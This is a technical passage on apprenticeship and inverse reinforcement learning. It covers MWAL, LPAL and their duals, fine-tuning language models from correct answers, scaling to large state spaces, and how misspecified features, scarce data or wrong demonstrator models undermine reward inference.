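To run MWAL without demonstrations, the user sets μE to zero. The algorithm then looks for

max over π of min over w of w·μ(π)

In the three-policy example, the solution is c, which is worth 6 under any allowed weights. When the demonstrator was included, the best mix also contained b, because the demonstrator had more of the second feature and so set a higher standard for it.

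The guarantee becomes V(ψ) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is the value of the new problem. The required number of rounds follows the same formula, without the term for trajectory length. The new v* can be negative, for example if every feature measures some kind of damage.

Without a demonstrator, the best choice depends on where the designer sets each feature's zero point. Subtracting 0.3 from the first feature in every state lowers its discounted total by 3 for every policy. If there is a demonstrator, their total also falls by 3, so all the leads stay the same. Without one, the feature expectations of a, b and c become (6, 2), (−1, 9) and (3, 6), and the best choice changes from c to a mix of a and c. The designer then has to decide how much of one feature is as good as a given amount of another, a judgement that the demonstrator would otherwise supply.

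### Learning from correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies closely related ideas to language models. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on questions paired with good answers. The standard method is likelihood maximisation, which adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. But a mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording, and the model needs to produce only one.

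Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action, so there are no later steps to plan for. They assume a known, finite list of candidate rewards rather than a short list of features, and each candidate specifies the correct answers to every question. To apply Syed and Schapire's analysis, we can make each candidate a feature. The true reward then puts a weight of one on a single feature, and k is the number of candidates. The list can be very large because the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log k.

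Joshi and colleagues prove that likelihood maximisation can fail in this setting even when every demonstration is correct. In one of their examples, the possible answers are 0 and 1. Under one candidate reward only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both answers always are. The first reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0, which is correct under both rewards. Suppose we maximise likelihood over all policies that are always correct under at least one of these rewards. The resulting policy answers 0 to every question in the training data, but it may answer 1 to every new question.

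Likelihood maximisation can also fail when it allows only policies that choose uniformly among the answers a candidate counts as correct. Suppose a question has 101 correct answers and the demonstrator always gives the same one. A false candidate counts that answer and 99 incorrect ones as correct. The observed answer has probability 1/100 under the false candidate and 1/101 under the true one, so likelihood maximisation picks the false candidate. Choosing uniformly among its answers gives a correct one only 1% of the time. More demonstrations of the same answer increase the false candidate's likelihood relative to the true one's.

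The alternative resembles MWAL. Every candidate reward starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it, where a candidate backs every answer it counts as correct. The learner then sees the demonstrator's answer but isn't told whether its own was right. It updates the weights as follows:

- A candidate that counts the demonstrator's answer as wrong drops to zero.
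- A candidate that counts the demonstrator's answer as right and the learner's as wrong doubles.
- A candidate that counts both as right stays the same.

In both examples above, the demonstrator's answer has the support of both candidates, so the learner gives it from the start.

With always-correct demonstrations, this learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidates. When it makes a mistake, its answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so each update removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises above N. Each mistake also doubles the weight of the true reward, which starts at 1, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed N. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many questions it faces.

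This rule could eliminate the true reward if the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, so Joshi and colleagues use smaller increases and decreases that depend on how far each answer falls short. Their method needs on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations to come within ε of an optimal demonstrator, and (log N)/ε² for an arbitrary one. The bound from Syed and Schapire's analysis is (log N)/ε² in both cases. With an optimal demonstrator, halving the error therefore takes twice as many demonstrations rather than four times as many. The new method also passes through the data only once, whereas MWAL compares each round's policy with the demonstrator on every feature.

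Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that the slower rate is unavoidable in general when the demonstrator may be poor. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of that accuracy, a learner must identify the more common answer, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations because the difference is so small. If the learner may give two answers and the better one counts, it can return both without estimating anything. In general, allowing two or more answers reduces the requirement to the order of 1/ε. This remains true when one policy must compete with the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

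Joshi and colleagues write that the reward these methods use in each round is "not the true reward, nor even a reward that rationalizes the demonstrator". This fairly describes a single round, in which the weights emphasise whatever the current policy does badly. But when v* is zero, MWAL's average weights approach a reward that does rationalise the demonstrator.

Joshi and colleagues' results are about how much data a learner needs, but the computation required is also an obstacle. A direct implementation stores one weight for every candidate reward. If the candidates are all possible settings of a network with a million 32-bit parameters, it would store up to 2 to the power of 32 million weights. Joshi and colleagues expect simplified versions might be practical, but leave open when these would work better than likelihood maximisation for fine-tuning a language model.

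## Solving the same game with one linear program

MWAL has to solve a planning problem in every round. Syed and colleagues show that a single linear program can solve the whole game if the solver chooses visit counts instead of action probabilities. Every visit to a state-action pair adds that pair's features to the total, so a policy with occupancy measure x has feature expectations

μᵢ(π) = Σ φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a)

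where the sum runs over all states and actions. (In LPAL the features can depend on the action as well as the state.) This formula is linear in x, whereas feature expectations are not a linear function of the action probabilities. LPAL solves

maximise B

subject to

Σ φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) − μ̂E,ᵢ ≥ B for every feature i

Σₐ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) T(s|s′,a′) for every state s

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

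Here p₀(s) is the chance of starting in state s, and the sum on the right of the second constraint runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The first constraint requires the policy's total for every feature to exceed the demonstrator's by at least B, so the largest possible B is the game value v*, apart from errors in the demonstrator's estimated totals. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the learned policy is worth at least v* − 2ε more than the demonstrator's. The program has a solution even when noise produces totals that no policy can match, because B can be negative.

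### Visit counts that belong to a real policy

The second set of constraints, the flow constraints, rules out visit counts that no policy could produce. The left side is the discounted number of visits to state s. On the right, p₀(s) accounts for runs that start in s, and the sum accounts for arrivals from other states or from s itself, discounted by one more step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as conservation of flow, meaning that the process enters each state at the same discounted rate as it leaves.

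Take the two-lane road with γ = 0.9, and suppose the driver starts in the slow lane and can stay or change lanes at every step. The flow constraints are

x(slow, stay) + x(slow, change) = 1 + 0.9[x(slow, stay) + x(fast, change)]

x(fast, stay) + x(fast, change) = 0.9[x(slow, change) + x(fast, stay)]

A driver who never changes lanes has x(slow, stay) = 10 and zeros elsewhere, which satisfies both constraints. Ten visits to the fast lane and none to the slow lane would violate the first constraint, reducing it to 0 = 1, because every trip starts in the slow lane.

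Once the solver has found x, the policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′)

Syed and colleagues prove that every x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of this policy. If y(s) denotes the total visits to s under x, then substituting x(s,a) = π(a|s)y(s) into the constraints gives one linear equation per state, with y as the only unknown. These equations have just one solution because γ is below 1. The policy's actual visit counts satisfy them, so y must equal those counts.

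The formula divides by zero in states the policy never reaches. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) has the agent choose actions uniformly at random there, and *Cross apprenticeship learning framework* (2022) avoids the problem by giving every state some chance of being the starting state. The choice doesn't affect the guarantee, but it matters if something unexpected pushes the agent into such a state.

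In an ordinary planning problem, the flow constraints define a set whose corners are the deterministic policies, so one of these policies is always optimal. LPAL's feature constraints create new corners, where the policy may have to randomise. Counting equations and unknowns shows that, with k features, a corner solution randomises in at most k − 1 states.

### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

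The flow constraints also let us replace the mixed policies that the projection algorithm and MWAL can return with a single stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. Because the constraints are linear, the average of several policies' occupancy measures also satisfies them. The stationary policy computed from that average has the same feature expectations as the mixture.

Suppose the driver tosses a coin before each trip. On heads they stay in the slow lane throughout, and on tails they change to the fast lane at once and remain there. The visit counts are:

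| | Slow, stay | Slow, change | Fast, stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The equivalent stationary policy changes to the fast lane with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, at each step in the slow lane, and never changes back. Averaging the action probabilities instead would raise that probability to 1/2, and the driver would spend 8.2 of the 10 discounted steps in the fast lane rather than 4.5.

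The two versions have the same value on average but produce different trips. With the coin, half of all trips never leave the slow lane, while under the stationary policy every trip that goes on long enough ends up in the fast lane. Syed and colleagues use the conversion in a variant called MWAL-Dual, which finds each round's policy by linear programming and returns a stationary policy at the end. They note that the conversion works equally well on the output of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms.

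### Where the reward weights are

LPAL and the Ng-Russell program are both linear programs, but the Ng-Russell program takes the demonstrator's policy as given and solves for a reward, while LPAL takes the demonstrator's feature totals as given and solves for a policy. LPAL therefore doesn't need a rule for avoiding the zero reward.

Reward weights still appear in LPAL, as the multipliers of the feature constraints. Each multiplier is the rate at which the best B falls as the demonstrator's total on that feature rises. In the three-policy example from the previous section, the demonstrator's totals were (4, 5) and the game value was 10/7. Raising the first total by 0.1 lowers B by 3/7 of 0.1, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 4/7 of 0.1. The multipliers are therefore (3/7, 4/7), the same as the adversary's best weights. They always sum to one, because raising every total by the same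 amount lowers B by that amount.

Most solvers report the multipliers along with the solution. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, work out what they mean by writing down the dual, a second linear program that chooses the multipliers. In terms of rewards (they use costs), the dual is

minimise Σ p₀(s) u(s) − w·μE

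subject to u(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) u(s′) for every state s and action a

with weights w that are non-negative and sum to one. For any given w, the smallest first term the constraints allow is the value of the best policy. The objective is then how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under w, which is the quantity that MWAL's average weights approximately minimise.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros prove that if the demonstrator is optimal, the solutions to the dual are exactly the allowed weights under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, so the ambiguity of the feasible reward set remains. Suppose the demonstrator follows policy c from the three-policy example, which is optimal for any first weight between 3/7 and 4/7. The simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner, would return one of the two extremes. If the demonstrator's true weights are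 (0.5, 0.5), c is worth 6 and b is worth 5.5, but the method might return (3/7, 4/7), under which b is as good as c.

Even if the demonstrator isn't optimal, LPAL's learned policy is optimal under the dual weights. A user who trained a planner on those weights could recover that policy or a different one that is equally good under them.

### How fast it is

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three variants of MWAL on square grids, using a desktop computer. Each action had a 30% chance of sending the agent to a random square. They divided each grid into square regions, gave each region its own feature, and drew a true reward that favoured a few regions. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy, and the algorithms received its exact feature totals. The table shows how many seconds each took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's, averaged over ten trials. The third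 MWAL variant, which plans by value iteration, was slower than the policy-iteration variant in every test.

| Grid | Regions | LPAL | MWAL with policy iteration | MWAL-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 64 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 47 |
| 64×64 | 64 | 31 | 85 | 3,652 |
| 256×256 | 64 | 589 | 1,470 | 29,989 |
| 48×48 | 64 | 8.6 | 35 | 792 |
| 48×48 | 576 | 16 | 352 | 847 |
| 48×48 | 2,304 | 11 | 1,402 | 1,128 |

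LPAL was the fastest method in every test. It was 2.5 times as fast as the fastest MWAL variant on the largest grid, and about 100 times as fast on the 48×48 grid with 2,304 regions, where every square has its own feature. So its speed advantage was greatest when there were many features, rather than many states.

Part of that gain probably comes from how Syed and colleagues implemented MWAL. The policy-iteration variant's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of features, which suggests that it evaluates each policy once per feature. Computing the policy's occupancy measure once would give the totals for all features. MWAL-Dual already does this, and its running time rose by less than half between 64 and 2,304 regions. Syed and colleagues suspect that MWAL-Dual is slow because of the overhead of calling the solver in every round.

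The 95% target, on the other hand, helps MWAL. Checking it requires the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have, so they might run many more rounds. LPAL needs no such stopping rule, and on these grids its policy should match the demonstrator's value up to the solver's precision. The agent is in exactly one region at every step, so the feature totals add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. A policy therefore can't exceed the demonstrator on one feature without falling below it on another. This makes the game value zero, so LPAL's policy must match the demonstrator on every feature.

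So the grid experiments also couldn't show whether LPAL improves on a flawed demonstrator. In a separate driving test with flawed demonstrators, LPAL's policies were worse than MWAL's. Syed and colleagues also didn't compare any learned weights with the true ones.

Supplying exact totals matters most where LPAL's advantage was largest, because a few recordings can't give good estimates for 2,304 separate squares. LPAL maximises the smallest lead, so a handful of squares that the demonstrator happened to visit unusually often could determine the answer. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes a related problem. With limited data from a large environment, most state-action pairs have a recorded count of zero, and a policy that matches the counts exactly may never visit them. Using fewer features would improve the estimates but might leave out something the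 demonstrator cares about.

### Large and continuous state spaces

LPAL has one variable for each state-action pair, plus B. On the 256×256 grid, that is 262,145 variables. If a state records the positions of ten cars, each with 20 possible positions, there are about ten trillion states.

Ho and Ermon's method builds on LPAL's formulation and handles large environments by representing the policy with a neural network. It has done well on hard benchmark tasks, but the optimisation problem is no longer convex, so training may not find the best policy.

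Another approach shrinks the program and keeps the problem convex. In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2021, first presented at a 2019 workshop), Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros restrict the occupancy measure to weighted sums of a few visit patterns that the user chooses. They let the reward weights have either sign, so the aim is to match the demonstrator's totals rather than exceed them. Since a sum of patterns may violate the flow constraints, they add a penalty for violations to the objective and minimise the result in small steps, each based on one randomly chosen state-action pair and one randomly chosen state. They prove a performance bound but don't test the algorithm. The bound on the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε can require sixteen times as many steps.

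The 2021 paper on primal-dual learning improves this to 1/ε². It returns to LPAL's non-negative weights and solves the program and its dual together, compressing both the visit counts and the values u(s). Each step needs only a few transitions from a simulator that can be started in any state. The number of steps and the number of demonstrations needed don't depend on the number of states. With three reward features, γ = 0.9 and a 95% chance of success, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 4,400 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The tolerance here applies to values multiplied by 1 − γ, which lie between −1 and 1.

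This guarantee has an extra error term for when no combination of the chosen visit patterns represents a good policy, and the term can be large. With γ = 0.9, if the closest available combination differs from the best policy's occupancy measure by a total of 0.01, the guarantee weakens by up to 0.4. More demonstrations don't reduce this error. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros acknowledge that good patterns are hard to choose, and suggest using the visit counts of several imperfect demonstrators that are easy to obtain. Their only experiment is a preliminary one on a small MDP, so it's still unclear how well the method works on the large problems it was designed for. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) compresses the flow constraints in a similar way, but not to learn from demonstrations.

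In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) use the same duality to find a reward, which was Ng and Russell's aim. When states and actions are continuous, the program has infinitely many variables and constraints, so they describe the reward and the value function with finitely many features and enforce the constraints only at randomly sampled points. A normalisation rules out trivial answers such as a zero reward. They prove how many samples are enough for a given accuracy, assuming that the environment changes smoothly and the demonstrator is optimal. Accuracy here means only that the demonstrator is nearly optimal under the learned reward.

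A prior guess about the reward is another way to choose among the candidates. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) minimise the squared distance from such a guess, weighted by a user-chosen strength, plus the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal. Their reward can take any value for each state-action pair, so they don't need a list of features. The drawback is that the bound on the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of states, or slightly faster than linearly without the guess.

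They tested this on a shop that can store up to 15 units. The demonstrator ordered too little stock, as if storage were much more expensive than it was:

| | Ordering cost | Storage cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the demonstrator acted on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The learned values were much closer to the true values than the ones the demonstrator acted on, but the initial guess was already close. Learning improved the ordering cost estimate, barely changed the price estimate, and made the storage cost estimate worse. A comparison with a planner that used only the initial guess would show how much the demonstrations contributed.

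## What happens when the assumptions do not hold

All the methods described so far rely on inputs the designer has to get right. The list of features is probably the easiest to get wrong, because nobody can check it against the unknown reward.

### Features that cannot express the reward

If the best linear combination of the features differs from the true reward by up to εR per step, MWAL's guarantee weakens by 2εR/(1 − γ), or 20εR at γ = 0.9. According to Syed and Schapire, Abbeel and Ng's bound for the projection algorithm needs a similar term.

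The factor of 20 is less serious than it looks, because the rewards also add up over many steps. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values lie between −10 and 10, so an error of 0.01 per step lowers the value by at most 1% of that range. At γ = 0.99, the factor and the width of the range are both 200. A large εR is the bigger danger, and it can occur when a feature is missing or has the wrong form.

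For example, Syed and Schapire built a driving simulator with three features. Speed is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the car's three speeds, and the other two features drop from 1/2 to 0 when the car touches another car or leaves the road. Suppose a driver on an empty road likes the medium speed best. No weight on speed can express this, since a positive weight makes fast driving best and a negative weight makes slow driving best. The closest allowed weights put two-thirds on speed:

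| Speed | True reward per step | Closest weighted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The guarantee therefore weakens by 6.7 at γ = 0.9, and the actual loss is 5. MWAL picks fast driving in every round because that policy is best whenever speed has a positive weight. Fast driving is worth 5 to this driver, whose own policy is worth 10.

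The projection algorithm can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If it starts from slow driving, it finds fast driving next and mixes the two equally. The average speed of the mix equals the driver's, so the algorithm stops with a distance of zero. But half the trips are slow and half are fast, and the mixed policy is also worth only 5. A designer who watched a few trips would see the problem, but one who looked only at the distance the algorithm reports would not.

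The designer could fix this by replacing speed with three yes-or-no features, one for each speed. These features could express the reward, but a longer list of features is harder to estimate from the same recordings.

### Too few demonstrations

In a predictable environment, a demonstrator who always starts in the same place and never varies produces the same run every time, so one long recording gives nearly exact feature totals. In a random environment, the states visited vary by chance from run to run. If something happens on 5% of runs, ten recordings have a 60% chance of missing it. If it appears in exactly one of the ten, its average rate in the recordings is twice the true rate.

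Boularias and Chaib-Draa, in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, point out two more problems with plain averages. The averages ignore the transition probabilities, although the algorithm already has them, and they cover a limited number of steps, while LPAL computes the learned policy's totals over an infinite future. With γ = 0.99, demonstrations of 50 steps contain only about 40% of the discounted total. If each region of a grid has its own feature, the learned policy's totals then add up to about 60 discounted steps more than the demonstrated ones. LPAL maximises the smallest difference between a learned total and the demonstrated one, so it spreads the extra steps over all the regions, including worthless ones.

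In tests from 2010, Boularias and Chaib-Draa gave several methods ten recordings of 50 steps each. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy on a grid where 90% of moves succeeded. One of the other methods was Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), which looks for a reward under which the demonstrator beats each alternative policy by a margin that grows with the number of differing actions. They also tried a simple copier that takes the most common recorded action among nearby squares. The average rewards per step were:

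| Grid | Features | Demonstrator | Copier | LPAL | Repaired LPAL | Repaired MMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 16×16 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 16×16 | 256 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 24×24 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 24×24 | 144 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 24×24 | 576 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

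LPAL with plain averages earned between 3% and 14% of the demonstrator's reward, and MMP with plain averages did no better in most of the tests. The theory also gives no useful guarantee for samples this small. For 64 features, ten trajectories and 95% confidence, the tolerance in MWAL's theorem is larger than the whole range of possible values.

On one map, the copier scored higher (0.63) than the optimal demonstrator (0.52), so differences of about 0.1 between methods may mean little. LPAL's shortfall is much larger.

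The repair uses the known transition probabilities to fill in what the recordings leave out. For each feature, it solves one extra planning problem to find the highest total that any policy can reach while agreeing with the demonstrator in every recorded state. LPAL then uses these totals in place of the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the guarantee still holds, because the demonstrator's true totals can't exceed the new ones.

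But the new totals may be far too high. Suppose the recordings miss a fork where the left road yields 10 units of the first feature and the right road yields 10 of the second. The demonstrator would always go left, so the true totals after the fork are (10, 0). The repair uses (10, 10), which no policy can reach. LPAL makes the smallest lead as large as possible by taking each road half the time, which gives (5, 5). This helps explain why the repaired version earned only 11% to 82% of the demonstrator's reward.

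For MMP, the repair instead uses one completed policy at a time, the one that does best under the current reward weights. This worked much better, but it requires an optimal demonstrator and makes the problem non-convex. There can be as many local optima as there are ways to fill in the missing actions, which is about a million with four actions and ten unrecorded squares.

All the reward-learning methods did badly on the larger grid with one feature per square. Boularias and Chaib-Draa explain that the recordings provide too little information about the rewards of squares the demonstrator never visited. On the smaller grid, the repaired MMP still did well with one feature per square, perhaps because 500 recorded steps can cover a larger share of 256 squares than of 576.

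Boularias and Chaib-Draa also tested the methods on two racetracks, where the state included the car's velocity. On one track the car always started in the same place, so a few recordings covered most of the reachable states, and MMP did well with plain averages. On the other track the car started at random positions, and MMP did well only with the repair. The copier did badly on both tracks because cars in neighbouring states often need different actions. LPAL failed on both, with or without the repair. LPAL assumes that more of every feature is good, and they say it was maximising features such as hitting obstacles.

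Each missing state also removes some inequalities from the Ng-Russell program, and the unknown action there can affect other inequalities, because the value of every state depends on what the demonstrator does later. To find all the rewards that fit, an observer would have to consider every way to complete the policy. Skalse and Abate leave sample sizes out of their analysis of ambiguity, but they cite Metelli and colleagues (2023) on how much data reward inference needs.

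### Unknown transition probabilities

The repairs above require known transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch how MWAL could work without them. The algorithm estimates the probabilities from the demonstrations and uses the estimates only for actions the demonstrator took often in a given state. In its model, every other action leads to an invented "dead state". As long as the dead state has a low reward, the planner avoids actions whose effects are unknown.

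The demonstrator rarely takes actions that lead to the dead state in the model, so the demonstrator's policy has nearly as high a value in the model as in the real environment. A policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator's in the model should therefore do about as well in the real environment.

But the pessimism makes it harder to improve on the demonstrator. If a driver never uses the fast lane, the model treats it as a dead end, and the learned policy avoids it even if the driver would be better off there.

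The number of trajectories that is enough to keep the added error on the order of ε is of order

|S|³|A|/(8ε³) · ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Leaving out the unspecified constant, a grid of 25 squares with four actions needs about 128 million trajectories for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The model uses its estimate for an action only after about 209,000 visits. Doubling the number of states, or halving ε, multiplies the number of trajectories by at least eight.

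Syed and Schapire report no test of this extension. The formula covers the worst case, so an ordinary problem may need far fewer recordings. A designer can also learn the transitions from other people's behaviour, or from an agent that acts at random, because a car responds to its steering in the same way whatever the driver wants.

### A wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses

Optimal choice and the noisy models described earlier are guesses about how people act on what they want. Skalse and Abate note that data from people differ detectably from data these models generate.

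Most models discount later rewards by the same factor at every step. Suppose a person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. If money is worth its face value, the first choice requires a daily discount factor below 0.909 and the second requires one above it, so no single factor fits both. Behavioural research suggests that people often discount in this uneven way.

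How much an error in the observer's model of the demonstrator matters depends on which model the observer uses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors still leave the learned reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that no error does if the observer assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. The Boltzmann model tolerates some errors. In this model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The learned reward then has the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

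A careless person meets this condition, but someone with a persistent bad habit does not. A smoker who wants to quit but accepts six out of ten cigarettes offered breaks it, and an observer using the Boltzmann model will infer that smoking is the better choice. Even when the condition holds, the learned reward may rank policies other than the best one incorrectly. The full ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the observer's sole mistake is about how noisy the person's choices are.

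An observer can also be wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For example, a person might avoid a bridge because it sometimes collapses. An observer who thinks the bridge is safe would conclude that the person dislikes something on the other side.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an error of this kind, however small, can leave the learned reward far from the true one. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated.

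Potential shaping shows how a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. If the observer assumes γ = 0.9 but the person's true discount factor is 0.91, the potentials don't cancel, and each arrival in a state with potential Φ leaves an extra reward of −0.01Φ. With a potential of 1,000, the extra reward is −10, which outweighs true rewards of around 1.

An algorithm that favors small rewards wouldn't select a potential of 1,000, so the usual damage may be much smaller. Suppose a person takes a reward of 1 now over a larger one ten steps later. If their true discount factor is 0.9, the later reward is at most 2.87, but an observer who assumes 0.95 would conclude that it is at most 1.67. This error is serious, but it shrinks as the assumed factor approaches the true one. Skalse and Abate also suggest that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results,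 provided the true reward is still a candidate.

A small error in the observed behaviour can provably cause the largest possible error in the reward. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9 and a noise level of λ = 0.3, a person whose rewards for the two states differ by 0.01 chooses the better state 50.75% of the time. An observer needs about 18,000 choices to distinguish this reliably from a coin toss, and with fewer may easily get the preference backwards.

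The distance measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it gives this mistake the maximum score of 1 even though the person would lose only 0.01 per step. But a much noisier person, with λ = 30 and rewards that differ by 1, behaves identically and would lose 1 per step. So the result is most worrying for people who have strong preferences but choose noisily.

These theorems describe possible failures but not how often they occur. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the models became more accurate, which suggests that an imperfect model can still be worth improving.

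### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They argue that an observer, who sees only the policy, can't infer both the planner and the reward function without further assumptions.

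Without assumptions about how a person chooses actions, any reward function can fit any behaviour. In the two-state world, a person who always goes to state 2 might be a good planner who prefers state 2, a planner who prefers state 1 but always chooses the worst action, or someone who acts out of habit and wants nothing. Watching the person in more environments doesn't settle which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever they do there.

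An observer who can't rule out any reward may cause a lot of harm. Suppose a machine has to act for the person being observed, starting from state 1, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. Whether the machine stays or moves to state 2 for good, it could lose up to 18 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin once to decide, its largest expected loss is 9. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that no policy can reduce the largest loss by more than half.

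The usual remedy would be to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few extra lines produce a reward of zero and a planner that always behaves this way. A realistic account would have to specify the person's goals and which of their habits are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a realistic account would also give an explanation of about the same length with the opposite goals.

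Critics reply that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference still seems to work even though a physicist could explain the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens. They add that the shortest program for producing the person's behaviour may be one that computes what the person wants and how they plan. If so, that program already contains the realistic account, and the habit explanation only makes it longer.

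This seems a good objection to the claim that simplicity must fail, but it doesn't show that simplicity succeeds. Physicists mostly need correct predictions, and any accurate account of behaviour would provide those too. But a machine that acts for someone must correctly separate that person's goals from their mistakes, and the shortest program for a brain may not contain a separate part for goals. The reversed account is also only slightly longer than the original, so the choice between opposite goals could depend on details of the programming language.

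In practice, the simple methods avoid this problem by making the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. The Ng-Russell program assumes a perfect planner, while MWAL and LPAL rule out the reversed explanation by taking the signs of the features as known. The danger is greatest for anyone who hopes to learn human values from behaviour without such assumptions.

### When a reward is worth estimating

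Copying the demonstrator's actions directly might be better than inferring a reward, since the inference can go wrong in all these ways. Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared the two approaches in *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013).

Their theory favours copying. If the copier picks the wrong action in a share εC of the states the demonstrator normally visits, and rewards are at most Rmax in size, its expected loss is at most

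2Rmax εC/(1 − γ)²

The corresponding bound for SCIRL, a method that learns a reward by classifying actions, has more error terms than the copying bound. This is weak evidence, though, because the SCIRL bound measures performance under the learned reward, while the copying bound measures it under the true reward. Both bounds can also be too loose to be useful. At γ = 0.99, the copying bound allows a loss of up to 200 in value for a copier that is wrong 1% of the time. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, that is the entire range of possible values.

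Piot and colleagues ran their experiments on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. For each MDP and each recording length, from 50 to 500 steps, they made 100 recordings of an optimal demonstrator and gave each method one recording at a time. They compared a copier with SCIRL and another reward-learning method, Relative Entropy, but didn't test MWAL or LPAL. They measured the share of the demonstrator's value that the learned policy lost.

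The results depended on the true reward:

| True reward | Original environment | Changed transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for every state and action | Copying did better as recordings grew longer | Copying did better |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | Reward learning improved and copying got slightly worse | With enough data, reward learning beat even a perfect copy |
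| A random value for every state, whatever the action | Reward learning did better | Reward learning beat a perfect copy with less data |

Piot and colleagues suggest that copying works well when the reward gives frequent feedback about each action. A wrong action then loses little reward, because similar rewards are available at the next step. If rewards are rare or depend only on the state, an action affects reward mainly through the states it leads to, so one mistake can put the agent on a bad path. Rewards that depend only on the state may also be easier to learn because there are fewer numbers to estimate.

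In the tests with changed transitions, each action could still lead to the same states, but with new probabilities. The "perfect copy" was the demonstrator's complete original policy, so extra data could not improve it. A learned reward let the agent make a new plan. This supports Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies, at least for moderate changes and the kinds of reward where planning ahead matters. It also shows that the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's theorems needn't be typical.

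The design gave reward learning an important advantage, because after learning a reward, the agent planned with the exact transition probabilities, including the new ones in the changed environments. The copier didn't use them, and it treated every state separately, so it had no information about states missing from the recording. A copier that could generalise from similar states might have done better, as the nearby-squares copier did on Boularias and Chaib-Draa's grids. The reward learners would probably have done worse with inaccurate transition probabilities.

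## When the learned policy can beat the demonstrator

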